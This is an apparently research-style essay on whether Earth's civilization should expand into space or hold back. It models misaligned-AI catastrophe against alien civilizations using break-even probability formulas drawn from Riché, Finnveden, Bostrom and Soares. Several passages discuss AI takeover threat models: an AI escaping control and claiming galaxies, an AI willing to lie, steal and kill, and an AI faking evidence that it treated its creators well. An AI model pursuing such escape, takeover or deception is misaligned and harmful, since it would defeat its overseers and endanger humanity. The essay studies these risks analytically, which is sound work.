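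Riché then allows for differences in difficulty by assuming that a probability near 50% is easier to change than one near 0% or 100%. Under this assumption, his formulas imply that a given effort to prevent misaligned expansion is about 38% as valuable as the same effort spent on alignment, in either scenario. But nobody has evidence of how difficult the two tasks actually are, and preventing expansion might be much easier than alignment or just as hard.

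One possible method is to train an AI from the start toward goals that would do little harm if it escaped control, such as a lack of interest in the distant future. If it turned out to accept correction, its developers could give it better goals later. But Finnveden has pointed out that if an AI has overthrown humanity, its training in obedience must have failed, which gives us less reason to expect that its other training worked. A takeover is also more likely to come from an AI that is willing to lie, steal and kill.

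Riché's argument complicates the case for work on controlling early AIs. Such work may prevent a catastrophe caused by an AI too weak to reach space, but humanity may then build a stronger misaligned AI that does expand into space. Leaving aside the lives saved on Earth, preventing the first catastrophe is worthwhile only if what humanity does next would be better, on average, than what others would do with the same region of space. Riché thinks it unlikely that this makes any current safety work harmful, but he does not rule it out.

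### Making a misaligned AI a better neighbor

Even if a misaligned AI will expand, people might be able to influence how it treats the civilizations it meets. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, suggests trying to prevent spite and an unwillingness to compromise. He also worries about rash early decisions. For example, an AI might commit to carrying out a threat to gain an advantage in bargaining before it knew who its neighbors were. If two civilizations did this, both could be worse off.

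"ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that our choices are evidence of what similar decision-makers far away will choose. If we help distant civilizations by their own standards, we have more reason to expect that others are helping us by ours. Finnveden estimates how much this should increase our concern for them. Let w be the average overlap between our values and those of other evolved civilizations, and r the strength of the connection between our choices and those of civilizations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. The importance of helping a random civilization is then multiplied by

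1 + r × (1 − w)/w.

His rough guesses of 18% for w and one-third for r give a result of about 2.5. He has little confidence in these numbers and suggests a range of 1.5 to 10. His calculation doesn't measure how valuable such work was to begin with, so even a tenfold increase might not make it a priority.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers what the others might want from us. By "cosmic host" he means whoever has the most influence at the largest scale, whether civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. Its members may share norms, much as countries do, and we would have moral and practical reasons to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen" that respects those norms.

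Bostrom thinks the host may care more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about its particular goals. Cooperation is easier for an AI whose goals need only limited resources. Most people, for example, would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. He suggests it may be technically easier to give an AI such a goal than to align it fully with what people want.

An AI that wanted only one galaxy could leave almost all of a territory of 500 million galaxies to others, which would solve most of the problem that concerns Riché. But it might still occupy the rest to protect the one it wanted.

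Bostrom also uses the cosmic host to argue tentatively against relinquishing superintelligence. A host that cannot physically reach our region might still influence it through a superintelligence that worked out the host's norms and followed them, so the host might dislike delays that made us much less likely ever to build one. It would have less reason to object if a leading developer paused for six months to check its safety measures, since competitors would soon catch up. It would have more reason to object to a worldwide ban, which would be more likely to become permanent.

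*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea depends on assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether advanced minds come to think alike, all of which need better support. Bostrom notes that a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs with the same goal might prefer our AI to be misaligned in the same way. His proposal for modest goals does not depend on any of this, because an AI that needed less space would be a better neighbor whether or not a cosmic host existed.

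### Would an AI be cautious because others might exist?

Even an AI with no concern for others might have selfish reasons to behave well. It could not know whom it would eventually meet, and some of those it met might punish it or refuse to trade with it if it had killed its creators. Killing humanity would be irreversible, and sparing it might mean giving up only one star out of more than 10¹⁹. The AI might therefore keep people alive as a precaution, and treat young alien civilizations well for the same reason.

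The strength of this reason depends on how the AI makes decisions. If it considers only the effects of its actions, it will spare humanity only if it expects somebody to find out and respond. If it thinks of itself as choosing for every AI that reasons as it does, it has a further reason to follow a rule it would want the others to follow. Finnveden suggests such an AI might give humanity a utopia the size of the solar system, if some distant civilizations care enough about what happens to young ones.

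A reputation for kindness may be unnecessary, however, if AIs can judge one another directly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, or together build a third AI that both trust. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that no general method can prove that dealing with an alien AI is safe, even with access to all of its code. There could still be exceptions, such as two AIs that redesign themselves to be easy to check. But an AI might hesitate to reveal its workings to a stranger that could exploit them. It could avoid that danger by instead offering evidence that it had treated its creators well, but such evidence could be easy to fake across millions of light years.

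The AI's caution would do little to protect the space that others would have used. An AI that expected to meet rivals would have a reason to treat them well, but also a reason to claim as many galaxies as possible before they arrived. People and young civilizations might survive on their own planets while the AI took everything around them. It would leave that space free only if it expected somebody to punish it for taking too much, or if it wanted little to begin with.

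### Could the AI's own use of space be valuable?

An expanding AI is harmful on balance only if m is less than d × a. Riché treats the AI's use of space as worthless and describes this as a middle position. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that misaligned AI might create positive value, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have raised the possibility that it would create negative value.

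Much of the disagreement is about whether the AI, or anything it built, would be conscious. MacAskill expects many conscious AIs after a takeover, though not necessarily ones with good lives. Soares expects a complex future with no one conscious in it. In a parable from his and Yudkowsky's supplement, an AI burns the inhabitants of Earth and other planets for fuel, then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows in which no two puppets ever say the same thing and which nobody is there to watch.

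Finnveden considers another reason to give some weight to an AI's goals. If our choices are correlated with those of misaligned AIs elsewhere, respecting such AIs' goals might be evidence that they respect ours. He thinks this correlation is probably weaker than the one with evolved aliens, and would be surprised if it justified giving an AI's goals more than half the weight of our own.

If d is 64% and a is 0.5, an AI that achieved 20% of the value of success would still be harmful, but the loss would fall from 0.32 to 0.12 per unit of space. One that achieved 50% would do more good than leaving the space to others. If aliens usually fail, an AI would need to achieve much less to be better than leaving the space to them. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, an AI that achieved 2% of the value of success would use the space slightly better than aliens would.

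## What probability of catastrophe makes expansion and restraint equally good?

In the earlier example, a successful civilization from Earth would create 100 units of value, and others would create 35 in the same space if that civilization stayed home. Suppose the only danger in going ahead is a misaligned AI that would take all the space and create no value. If p is the probability of that catastrophe, going ahead has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p), and staying home has a value of 35. The two options are equally good when p is 65%. In an empty universe, they would be equally good only when p was almost 100%.

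Now suppose the only danger is a plague that kills everyone in the expanding civilization. Other civilizations would still create their 35 units afterward, so even the worst outcome of expanding would leave space used at least as well as staying home would. Expanding therefore has the higher expected value at almost any probability of catastrophe. The break-even probability p* depends on what other civilizations would do with the space and whether the catastrophe would keep them out of it.

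### Deriving the formula

The general calculation measures everything in units of what a successful Earth civilization would create. It has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Success | 1 |
| Restraint | s + da |
| Expanding catastrophe | m |
| Non-expanding catastrophe | da |

Here s is the value a civilization can achieve at home, and m is the value a misaligned AI would create. The product da, the displacement share times the relative alien value, is the value others would create in the space that Earth's civilization left to them. Others also hold space that Earth's civilization could never have claimed, but the calculation omits it for now because its value is the same in all four cases.

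Let q be the share of catastrophes that expand. The average catastrophe is then worth qm + (1 − q)da, and the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) + p × [qm + (1 − q)da].

Setting this equal to the value of restraint, s + da, and solving for p gives

p* = (1 − s − da) / (1 − qm − (1 − q)da).

The numerator is how much better success is than restraint, and the denominator is how much better success is than an average catastrophe. If there are no aliens and the AI creates nothing, da and m are both zero, and the formula reduces to p* = 1 − s, the result for an empty universe.

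The table shows p* when s is close to zero and a misaligned AI creates nothing:

| d | a | All catastrophes expand (q = 1) | Half expand (q = 0.5) | One in ten expands (q = 0.1) | None expand (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 68% | 81% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.64 | 1 | 36% | 53% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| 0.84 | 0.9 | 24% | 39% | 76% | Almost 100% |

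The two displacement shares come from Finnveden and Riché. If misaligned AI is the only danger, the column for q = 0.5 matches Riché's guess that a misaligned AI would expand only half the time.

### If the catastrophe leaves space to others

When no catastrophe expands, the formula simplifies to

p* = 1 − s/(1 − da).

Aliens hardly change this result. If s is 10⁻²⁰ and da is 0.64, p* is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ below 1. Other civilizations make restraint and catastrophe more valuable by exactly the same amount. A civilization that holds back gains only its own life at home, which counts for almost nothing if value grows in proportion to resources.

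As in an empty universe, the formula gives almost no weight to the people a catastrophe would kill. Someone who thinks killing everyone alive would be as bad as losing a tenth of a successful future could add 0.1 to the denominator. For catastrophes that don't expand, p* is then 91% in an empty universe and 78% if da is 0.64. Aliens matter in this version because they reduce what success would add without making the deaths less bad.

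The formula also assumes that others would replace as much after a catastrophe as after restraint, which may be wrong if another intelligent species could evolve on Earth. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 exchange in which MacAskill said, as an example, that someone could reasonably put 90% on another technologically capable species evolving if humans died out, and 90% on aliens settling the places we would have settled. If those chances are independent and either replacement would do as well as we would, there is a 1% chance that nobody replaces us after extinction. After restraint, the chance is 10% if humans stay on Earth and prevent a successor from evolving. Counting only how space is used, even certain extinction would then be better than restraint.

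Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason not to treat the use of space as the only thing that matters. The difference also shrinks if a civilization that gives up expansion eventually dies out anyway, since a new species could evolve after that extinction too.

### If the catastrophe expands

When every catastrophe expands and the AI creates nothing, the formula becomes

p* = 1 − s − da.

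Each percentage point of value that others would have created lowers the acceptable risk by one percentage point. Having less room to expand matters much less, since it only raises s. Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, writes that even if friendly aliens exist, a sphere with a radius of about 250 million light years may be at stake for us. By Ord's figures, such a sphere contains about 70,000 of the 20 billion galaxies that light leaving Earth could reach. Even then, the Sun would supply only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the sphere's energy. Neighbors would have to confine Earth's civilization to about ten stars like the Sun for the smaller territory to bring p* down to 90%.

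Someone who thinks value grows more slowly than resources would use a larger s. If life at home could achieve 30% of the value of successful expansion, and da were 0.32, p* would be 38%. But the same view may also imply a lower da. If a second galaxy adds less value than the first, spare galaxies would add little to alien civilizations that already had millions. With the same s and no alien contribution, p* would be 70%.

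The more valuable the AI's own activities are, the higher p* is. With d = 0.64, a = 0.5 and q = 1, an AI that achieved 20% of the value of success would raise p* from 68% to 85%. If the AI instead filled space with suffering half as bad as success would be good, p* would fall from 68% to 45%.

### When the risk stops mattering

For some inputs, p* is greater than 1 or less than 0, so one option is better whatever the risk. If d is 0.84 and aliens would do as much harm per unit of space as a successful Earth civilization would do good, da is −0.84. If every catastrophe produces an AI that expands but creates nothing good or bad, p* is 1.84. Expansion would then be better than restraint even if the AI were certain to escape control, because the AI would keep the aliens out.

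More generally, going ahead is better at any risk when

q × (m − da) > s.

With s near zero, this is true whenever some catastrophes lead to expansion and a misaligned AI would use the space even slightly better than aliens would. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, da is about 0.015. If all catastrophes lead to expansion, p* is 98.5% when the AI creates nothing of value, but just over 100% when it creates 2% of the value of success. Nobody can estimate the value of alien or AI civilizations to within half a percentage point, so this result doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

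Restraint is better whatever the probability of catastrophe if da is greater than 1. For that, aliens would have to create more than 1.56 times as much value per unit of space as our descendants would if d is 0.64, or more than 1.19 times as much if d is 0.84. Even successful expansion would then do harm, because it would keep space from aliens who would have created more value with it.

### Harm outside the AI's territory

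A misaligned AI might also do harm in places that Earth's civilization would never have claimed, for instance by attacking its neighbors or sending them dangerous programs. Let x be the value it destroys there, in the same units as before. If all catastrophes expand,

p* = (1 − s − da) / (1 − m + x).

If d is 0.64, a is 0.5 and the AI creates nothing, p* is 68% without this extra harm. If the AI could overrun only newly settled galaxies, and these amounted to 0.3% of a territory the size of its own, x would be 0.0015 and p* would fall by a tenth of a percentage point. If its signals destroyed as much value as a successful Earth civilization would create, x would be 1 and p* would fall to 34%.

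The extreme case is vacuum decay. In Finnveden's model, Earth's civilization gets about 5% of the space within reach on average, and others get to nearly all the rest first. They would have about 19 units of space for each of ours. If each of their units is worth half a unit of value, destroying them all would make x about 9.5 and lower p* to about 6%. But the others would have billions of years to use much of that space before the collapse reached them, so the loss would be smaller. Also, x is an average over all expanding catastrophes, so if only one in 100 ended in vacuum decay and the rest did no extra harm, p* would be about 62%.

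If a successful civilization would do some of the same harm, x should include only the extra harm from the AI.

### Why a small chance of an empty universe can dominate

To calculate d, we must weight each possible universe in proportion to the space Earth's civilization could claim there, as in the earlier example of two worlds. A simple average would give a universe where we could claim 50 million galaxies as much influence as one where we could claim 10 billion.

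Those are roughly the territories at stake in two simple cases. In an empty universe, probes traveling at 80% of light speed could claim about 10 billion galaxies that nobody else would ever use. In a crowded one, using Finnveden's median rate for how often expanding civilizations appear, Earth's civilization could claim about 0.5% as many, and others would settle nearly all of those without us. Suppose others would do as well as our descendants, every catastrophe expands and the AI creates nothing. Then p* is almost 100% in the empty universe and almost zero in the crowded one. The table shows the result for someone unsure which universe we live in:

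| Probability that the universe is empty | p* from a simple average | Correct p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.5% |

A 1% chance of an empty universe is enough to raise p* to 67%, because Earth's civilization could claim 200 times as much territory there as in the crowded universe. For the same reason, p* in MacAskill's example depends heavily on what his 90% means. It is 10% if the 90% is the share of our expected territory that others would take, but 96% if the 90% is the probability that we live in the crowded universe described here.

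In reply to MacAskill, Ord wrote that we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he considered other civilizations quite plausible and worth analyzing. Given the numbers above, anyone who agrees with him should put p* above 99%, even if the aliens in the crowded universe would be as good as us.

This changes if the probabilities do not yet account for how many civilizations are in our position. Someone who accepts SIA, or who chooses as if deciding for every copy of us, should weight each universe by the number of copies of us it contains. If the crowded universe contained 200 times as many copies as the empty one, the total territory at stake would be the same in both. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two universes would then get a p* of 50%.

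Finnveden's 64% and Riché's 84% already include this weighting and the chance of an empty universe, so raising p* again to allow for an empty universe would count that chance twice. People who reject both SIA and the argument from copies should instead use a much lower d, which brings p* close to 100% unless they think aliens would be extraordinarily good or the AI extraordinarily harmful.

### Using the estimates of alien value

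Riché estimates that other civilizations would replace 75% of the value of expansion from Earth. He uses this estimate as a measure of what he calls the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that creating a civilization that expands from Earth adds little value compared with improving one that will expand anyway.

The 75% is relative to the average expansion from Earth, including failures, while the formula measures value relative to a successful expansion, so p* is not simply 25%. In Riché's optimistic scenario, da is about 0.5. p* is 50% if every catastrophe leads to expansion, and 67% if half do, as he assumes. In his pessimistic scenario, the average expansion is worth so little that p* is above 98% in both cases. The 24% in the earlier table applies only if aliens would achieve 90% of what a successful Earth civilization would.

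Riché is also very unsure how alien expansion compares with ours. His speculative 80% range runs from a quarter as much value per unit of space to twice as much. In the optimistic scenario, if every catastrophe leads to expansion, the low end gives a p* of 86%. At the high end, da is above 1, so restraint is better even with no risk of catastrophe. We can still compare the two options despite this wide range, because when every catastrophe leads to expansion and d is fixed, only the average value of a matters. But much of that average may come from unlikely cases in which aliens do far better or worse than we would, and those are the hardest to judge.

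Soares's essay provides another way to estimate a. If a random alien species that had aligned its own AI took over the space around us, his rough odds correspond to about a 1% chance of a strong utopia, 1% of a weak utopia, 43% of a "pretty good" future, 49% of a mediocre one and 5% of a weak dystopia. By a strong utopia he means a future that achieves at least 95% of what is possible. A pretty good future is at least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. For a misaligned AI from Earth, he puts nearly all the probability on mediocre futures, about 90% of it on ones with little or no consciousness.

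His categories do not have exact values, so a and the risk worth accepting depend heavily on how much better the best futures are than pleasant ones. Suppose a strong utopia is worth 1, a weak one 0.5, a pretty good future (a galaxy of people about as happy as we are) 0.1, and the others nothing. Then a is about 0.06 and, with Riché's displacement share and an expanding AI that creates nothing, p* is 95%. If a pretty good future is instead worth 0.5, a is 0.23 and p* is 80%.

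Soares thinks that permanently giving up superintelligence would be a disaster, partly because he expects superhuman intelligence to make a vastly better future possible. His numbers support that view unless the alternative is almost certain to fail. But he expects AI built with anything like current methods to go wrong by default, so he wants people to solve the alignment problem before they build superintelligence.

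### Where effort does the most good

Riché's model of different ways to reduce risk asks where additional effort does the most good, not whether a civilization should give up a technology. The table gives the value of changing the relevant probability by a fixed amount in his optimistic scenario, relative to alignment work. It does not allow for differences in how hard the changes would be:

| Type of work | If others would replace nothing | If others would replace 75% |
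|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from nuclear war or pandemics | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.50 |
| Making whatever expands from Earth more likely to be aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing effort equally between preventing extinction and alignment | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Aliens make preventing ordinary extinction a quarter as valuable, but they don't change the value of alignment. Riché thinks the last row approximates current AI safety work, and that this work should focus more on alignment.

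The change could affect how funders spend money. By his count, the funder Open Philanthropy spent 4% of its 2024 grants on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% on risks from advanced AI. But the model leaves out the people a pandemic would kill, and their deaths are a strong reason to prevent one even if other civilizations would use the galaxies just as well.

The same model could never favor relinquishment. Let S be the probability that something expands from Earth, and g the average value of that expansion. Leaving space to others is worth 0.75g, so going ahead adds

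S × (g − 0.75g) = 0.25 × S × g.

This is positive no matter how likely the AI is to be misaligned. Even with a 99% chance of failure, going ahead is better than restraint, because Riché assumes that aliens would be nearly as likely to fail.

If da instead stayed at 0.5 while humanity's chance of aligning its AI fell to 1%, restraint would become the better choice. If half of misaligned AIs expanded, p* would be 67%, far below the 99% risk of misalignment. Going ahead would be worth about 0.26, and restraint about 0.5. The case for restraint in a crowded universe depends on others being considerably more likely to succeed than we are.

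### Published estimates for advanced AI

Several researchers have published break-even probabilities for advanced AI, but they count the welfare of humans and leave out aliens. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares faster economic growth with a one-time risk that everyone dies. Using the technology is worthwhile if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with safe AI).

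This has the same form as p* = 1 − s − da, with ordinary human life in place of the value of restraint. The difference is that Jones doesn't treat ordinary human life as negligible. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits from AI:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
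|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Welfare can grow without limit if risk aversion is 1 or less, but has a ceiling if it is higher. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With risk aversion of 2, this puts their current welfare at six-sevenths of the ceiling, so even unlimited wealth could raise it by only a sixth. Halving the death rate makes so much difference because this ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives.

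*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a similar method and finds a much lower threshold. In its main case, AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, risk aversion is 1.5, and the discount rate on future welfare is 3% per year. Building the AI is worthwhile only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Lowering risk aversion to 1 raises the threshold to 45%.

The 0.28% figure depends on an implausible assumption about how well off people already are. The published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value in the model. With risk aversion of 1.5, this puts people within half a percent of the ceiling on well-being and makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones uses a ratio of six, based on evidence about what people will pay to lower their risk of death, so his thresholds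 are more credible, although he stresses that they are illustrative rather than exact.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 if it succeeded, because medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately increases their life expectancy if

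(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, the best delay is usually between zero and several years, although it can be longer if the initial risk is high and progress is slow. He also reviews earlier models that weigh economic growth, life expectancy and safety research against the risk of catastrophe. In one, by Binder, it is best to wait until safety is improving no faster, in proportional terms, than other dangers are accumulating. As Bostrom describes them, none of these models includes aliens. He leaves aliens out of his own model as one of several "arcane" considerations and postpones future generations to later work.

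Adding aliens to any of these three calculations would barely change the result. They would probably take hundreds of millions of years to reach the space we left alone, long after the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, gives welfare less weight the further in the future it is. Even at 0.2% per year, the lowest discount rate Growiec and Prettner consider, welfare a million years from now has a weight of about e^(−2,000). Aliens would begin to matter only if the rate were closer to one in a billion per year.

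## What if other civilizations face the same risk and reason the same way?

The calculations so far assume that other civilizations settle a fixed share of the space that Earth's civilization leaves alone and do a fixed amount of good with it. But those civilizations had to survive dangers of their own to reach space, and some may have considered staying home. If they tend to fail as we might, or to hold back when we do, leaving space to them is worth less.

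### Others can lose control of their AI too

Let f be the fraction of other civilizations' space that ends up under the control of AIs that create nothing of value. Suppose others use the rest as well as a successful Earth civilization would, so that a = 1 − f. If life at home counts for almost nothing and every catastrophe on Earth produces an expanding AI that is equally worthless, the break-even probability is

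p* = 1 − d(1 − f).

| Share of others' space under worthless AI (f) | p* if d is 64% | p* if d is 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 16% |
| 10% | 42% | 24% |
| One-third | 57% | 44% |
| 50% | 68% | 58% |
| 90% | 94% | 92% |

Going ahead is better whenever Earth's chance of success is more than d times the chance that others succeed. If others succeed in two-thirds of their space and d is 64%, Earth needs about a 43% chance of success.

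Because f measures space, it leaves out civilizations that AI destroys before they expand. Ivliev discusses the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that AI commonly ends or destabilizes civilizations before they can live on more than one planet. Such failures don't lower a, and estimates of d already exclude them. If a third of civilizations lose control of their AI but only half of those AIs expand, f is 20%, not 33%. But an AI that spread 10% faster than other expanders would cover 33% more volume before it met anyone, which could raise f from 33% to about 40%.

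### If everyone runs the same risk

Now suppose that other civilizations are exactly as likely to fail as we are, so f = p. Going ahead is worth 1 − p, and staying home is worth s + d(1 − p). Going ahead is therefore better if

p < 1 − s/(1 − d).

With s at 10⁻²⁰ and d at 64%, the right-hand side is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ below 1. A high risk of failure makes our expansion less valuable, but it reduces the value of leaving space to others by the same proportion. Our attempt has the same odds of success as theirs, and it would also use some space that nobody else would reach.

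The threshold falls well below 100% only if d is extremely close to 100% or life at home is worth a good deal. In the simple model of crowding, where all civilizations start at once, the threshold falls to 90% only if more than 40 others are within range. Someone unsure how crowded the universe is could hardly have an average d as high as that implies. But if life at home were worth 10% of a successful expansion, the threshold would be 72% with d at 64%, and 38% with d at 84%.

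For someone who thinks value grows with resources, restraint is better only if Earth is considerably riskier than the civilizations that would replace it, so the source of the risk matters. Suppose we initially give every civilization a 50% chance of failure, and new evidence raises our estimate for Earth to 80%. If the evidence shows that aligning AI is harder than we thought, others probably face an 80% risk too. With d at 64%, going ahead is then worth 0.20 and staying home about 0.13. If the evidence instead shows that Earth's developers are unusually careless, the others' risk is still 50%, and staying home is worth 0.32. Learning that alignment is harder would still be a good reason to wait and work on it, but it does little to support giving up forever.

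### Is Earth riskier than most?

Soares thinks most alien species solve their version of the alignment problem. His "wild" guess is that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He admits he has little argument for this beyond a sense that the problem is hard but not extremely hard, and that any species has a strong interest in solving it. A species could also be better equipped than humans in several ways. One with a hive mind, for example, would have no rival groups racing one another and could take its time.

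He is much more pessimistic about humanity, which he thinks is rushing to build a technology that is hard to contain because software is easy to copy. If he is right about both, Earth faces more risk than the average civilization. If f is one-third and d is 64%, p* is 57%, and someone who puts Earth's risk well above that should favor restraint.

But Earth's behavior is also our only evidence about how species behave at this stage. Soares says he would guess lower than a third if the one species he has seen did not seem so determined to destroy itself. A single example can matter a lot to someone who starts out unsure. Suppose we think the share of species that are reckless is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so the expected share is 50%. Observing that our own species is reckless makes 90% nine times as likely as 10%, which raises the expected share to 82%.

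It is hard to say whether recklessness is common for other reasons. Competition between groups may drive most species to develop advanced technology, in which case many of them will also race to build AI. But careful species lose almost nothing to reckless ones on other planets, since even a million years of delay barely reduces the space within reach. The pressure to hurry comes from rivals on the same planet, so how common recklessness is depends on how divided other species usually are, which nobody knows.

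The comparison matters less given Soares's own values, because he thinks a random alien species would create far less value than humanity even if its AI did exactly what the species wanted. If successful aliens created 1% as much value per unit of space as our descendants, p* would be above 99% however good the aliens were at alignment.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Other civilizations may face the same choice between going ahead and giving up. Whether that should affect our decision depends partly on how we think about choices that are connected but don't influence each other.

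Suppose two nearly identical people are in separate rooms. Each can pay $1 to give the other $10, and each is 90% likely to make the same choice as the other. Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act that would cause the best results. Neither person can affect the other's choice, so each should keep the dollar. Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would give them reason to expect the best results. Each should therefore pay, because paying is evidence that the other will pay too. Someone who pays can expect to end up $8 ahead on average, compared with $1 for someone who keeps the dollar.

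Critics say that evidential decision theory confuses signs with causes. They argue that it could lead a person to avoid the doctor because a visit is evidence of illness. Defenders reply that patients already know their symptoms, so deciding to go gives them no new evidence that they are ill. Philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right.

A causal decision theorist holds that our choice cannot change the plans of distant civilizations, even if those plans are hard to predict, so it does not change d. An evidential decision theorist treats our staying home as evidence that civilizations that reason as we do will also stay home, leaving fewer to settle the space.

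### When a whole group stays home

The simple model of crowding can show how much this matters. Let D be the average number of expanding civilizations within range of any point, and let c be the share of them that would make the same choice as us. If everyone goes ahead, they fill 1 − e^(−D) of space, and our group gets a share c of that. If the group stays home, the others fill only 1 − e^(−(1−c)D). The fraction of the group's space that others would take is therefore

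d = 1 − [e^(−(1−c)D) − e^(−D)] / [c(1 − e^(−D))].

| Share of civilizations that choose as we do (c) | d if D is 3 | d if D is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 64% | 99% |
| 90% | 19% | 59% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

If every civilization chose as we do, each would leave space for neighbors who never came, and p* would be almost 100%, as in an empty universe. But a fairly weak connection between their choices hardly matters, because in a crowded universe even half of the civilizations can fill nearly all of the space.

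### Would our copies leave the space empty?

The case for a high displacement share seems contradictory. Anthropic decision theory (ADT) produces the estimates of 64% and 84% by counting the choices of all our copies. But if we give up expansion, so do they, and it may seem that nobody is left to take the space.

The contradiction disappears if only exact copies of us count, because they are much too far away to be our neighbors. Each copy has its own neighbors, who are not copies and can still settle the space it leaves. Riché likewise finds that when only exact copies matter, the displacement share is the same for the whole group as for one civilization.

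The same problem arises when other civilizations' choices are less closely connected to ours. Riché's case for raising d above 84% gives crowded worlds extra weight because they contain civilizations roughly like ours. Unlike exact copies, those civilizations could live nearby. If their choices match ours closely enough to justify the extra weight, we should also expect many of them to stay home when we do. A calculation that includes the extra weight but ignores this effect will overestimate d.

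People who get a high d from the self-indication assumption (SIA) and use causal decision theory avoid this problem, because they think we probably have many neighbors and treat those neighbors' choices as fixed. They still have to predict those choices, and if the case for restraint persuades people on Earth, that is some reason to think it persuades other civilizations too.

### How closely might their choices match ours?

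There is no good estimate of how much evidence one civilization's choice provides about another's. Finnveden considers a narrower question about people, comparing how much evidence your choice to cooperate provides about those who share your values and those who don't. The argument for cooperating is much the same whatever your values are, which suggests that the evidence is about equally strong for both groups. But your choice may be evidence mainly about people who are especially like you, and sharing your values may be part of that likeness. He guesses that the evidence about people with different values is at least 10% as strong as the evidence about people who share yours.

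In an earlier draft, Finnveden gives two reasons to expect a closer match with evolved aliens than with misaligned AIs. The aliens' minds are probably more like ours, and so are the decisions they face. We can't infer from either reason how many neighbors would stay home if we did. Judging by the table, more than half would have to stay home for correlated restraint to have much effect on d.

Finnveden points out that under evidential decision theory, people can influence only what they have not yet learned. If astronomers saw a civilization spreading toward us, we would already know that it had left home, so our choice would no longer be evidence about whether it had.

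Correlated choices can also slightly strengthen the case for putting a little less effort into preventing extinction from causes other than AI. Finnveden treats our doing so as evidence that distant aliens with different values are doing the same. If some of them die out and their neighbors share our values, those neighbors gain space. In effect, civilizations in different parts of the universe would be trading territory without communicating.

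He considers this effect minor and would be surprised if it justified giving a random alien species' values more than half the weight of our own. If this were the only reason aliens' use of space mattered to us, a would be at most 0.5. With d at 64%, p* would then be at least 68%. The argument also works only for people who care about what happens in places no signal from Earth could ever reach.

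### The same rule can lead to different choices

Civilizations that reason alike do not have to act alike. They might all follow the rule that only those with a low risk of catastrophe should expand. Suppose half have a 20% risk and half have an 80% risk, every failure produces a worthless AI that expands, and filling all of space successfully has a value of 100:

| Average number within range (D) | Value if everyone expands | Value if only the safer half expands |
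|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 48 | 62 |
| 10 | 50 | 79 |

The rule improves the outcome in a crowded universe because the safer civilizations settle most of the space that the riskier ones leave alone. In a sparse universe, much of that space would stay empty, so the riskier civilizations should go ahead too. If all civilizations had the same risk, holding some of them back would only leave more space unused.

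The rule works only if civilizations can judge their own risk, and a species that is bad at controlling AI may also be bad at noticing the danger. Reckless civilizations that believe they are safe will expand anyway. If careful ones worry more and stay home, the rule could leave most of the space to misaligned AIs.

### Restraint as evidence about everyone else

Our choice to stay home would also be some evidence that other civilizations stay home, even those that don't reason as we do.

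Let k be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that eventually expand. Under SIA, we already have reason to think k is low. Olson and Ord show that if humanity begins to expand, the estimate of k should rise back toward its value before SIA was applied. If humanity stays home, the estimate should fall, but by much less. In the earlier example, someone using SIA was 98% confident that k was 1% rather than 50%. Learning that humanity had stayed home would raise that confidence only to 99%, while learning that it had expanded would lower it to 50%.

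Under SIA, a lower k also does little to reduce d. SIA then favors a universe with more civilizations at our stage, so about as many expand as before. This no longer holds if there are too few planets for the extra civilizations. In Finnveden's model, expanding civilizations are so rare compared with Earth-like planets that k could be tiny before planets ran short. But biology might set a tighter limit if we learned that civilizations rarely evolve.

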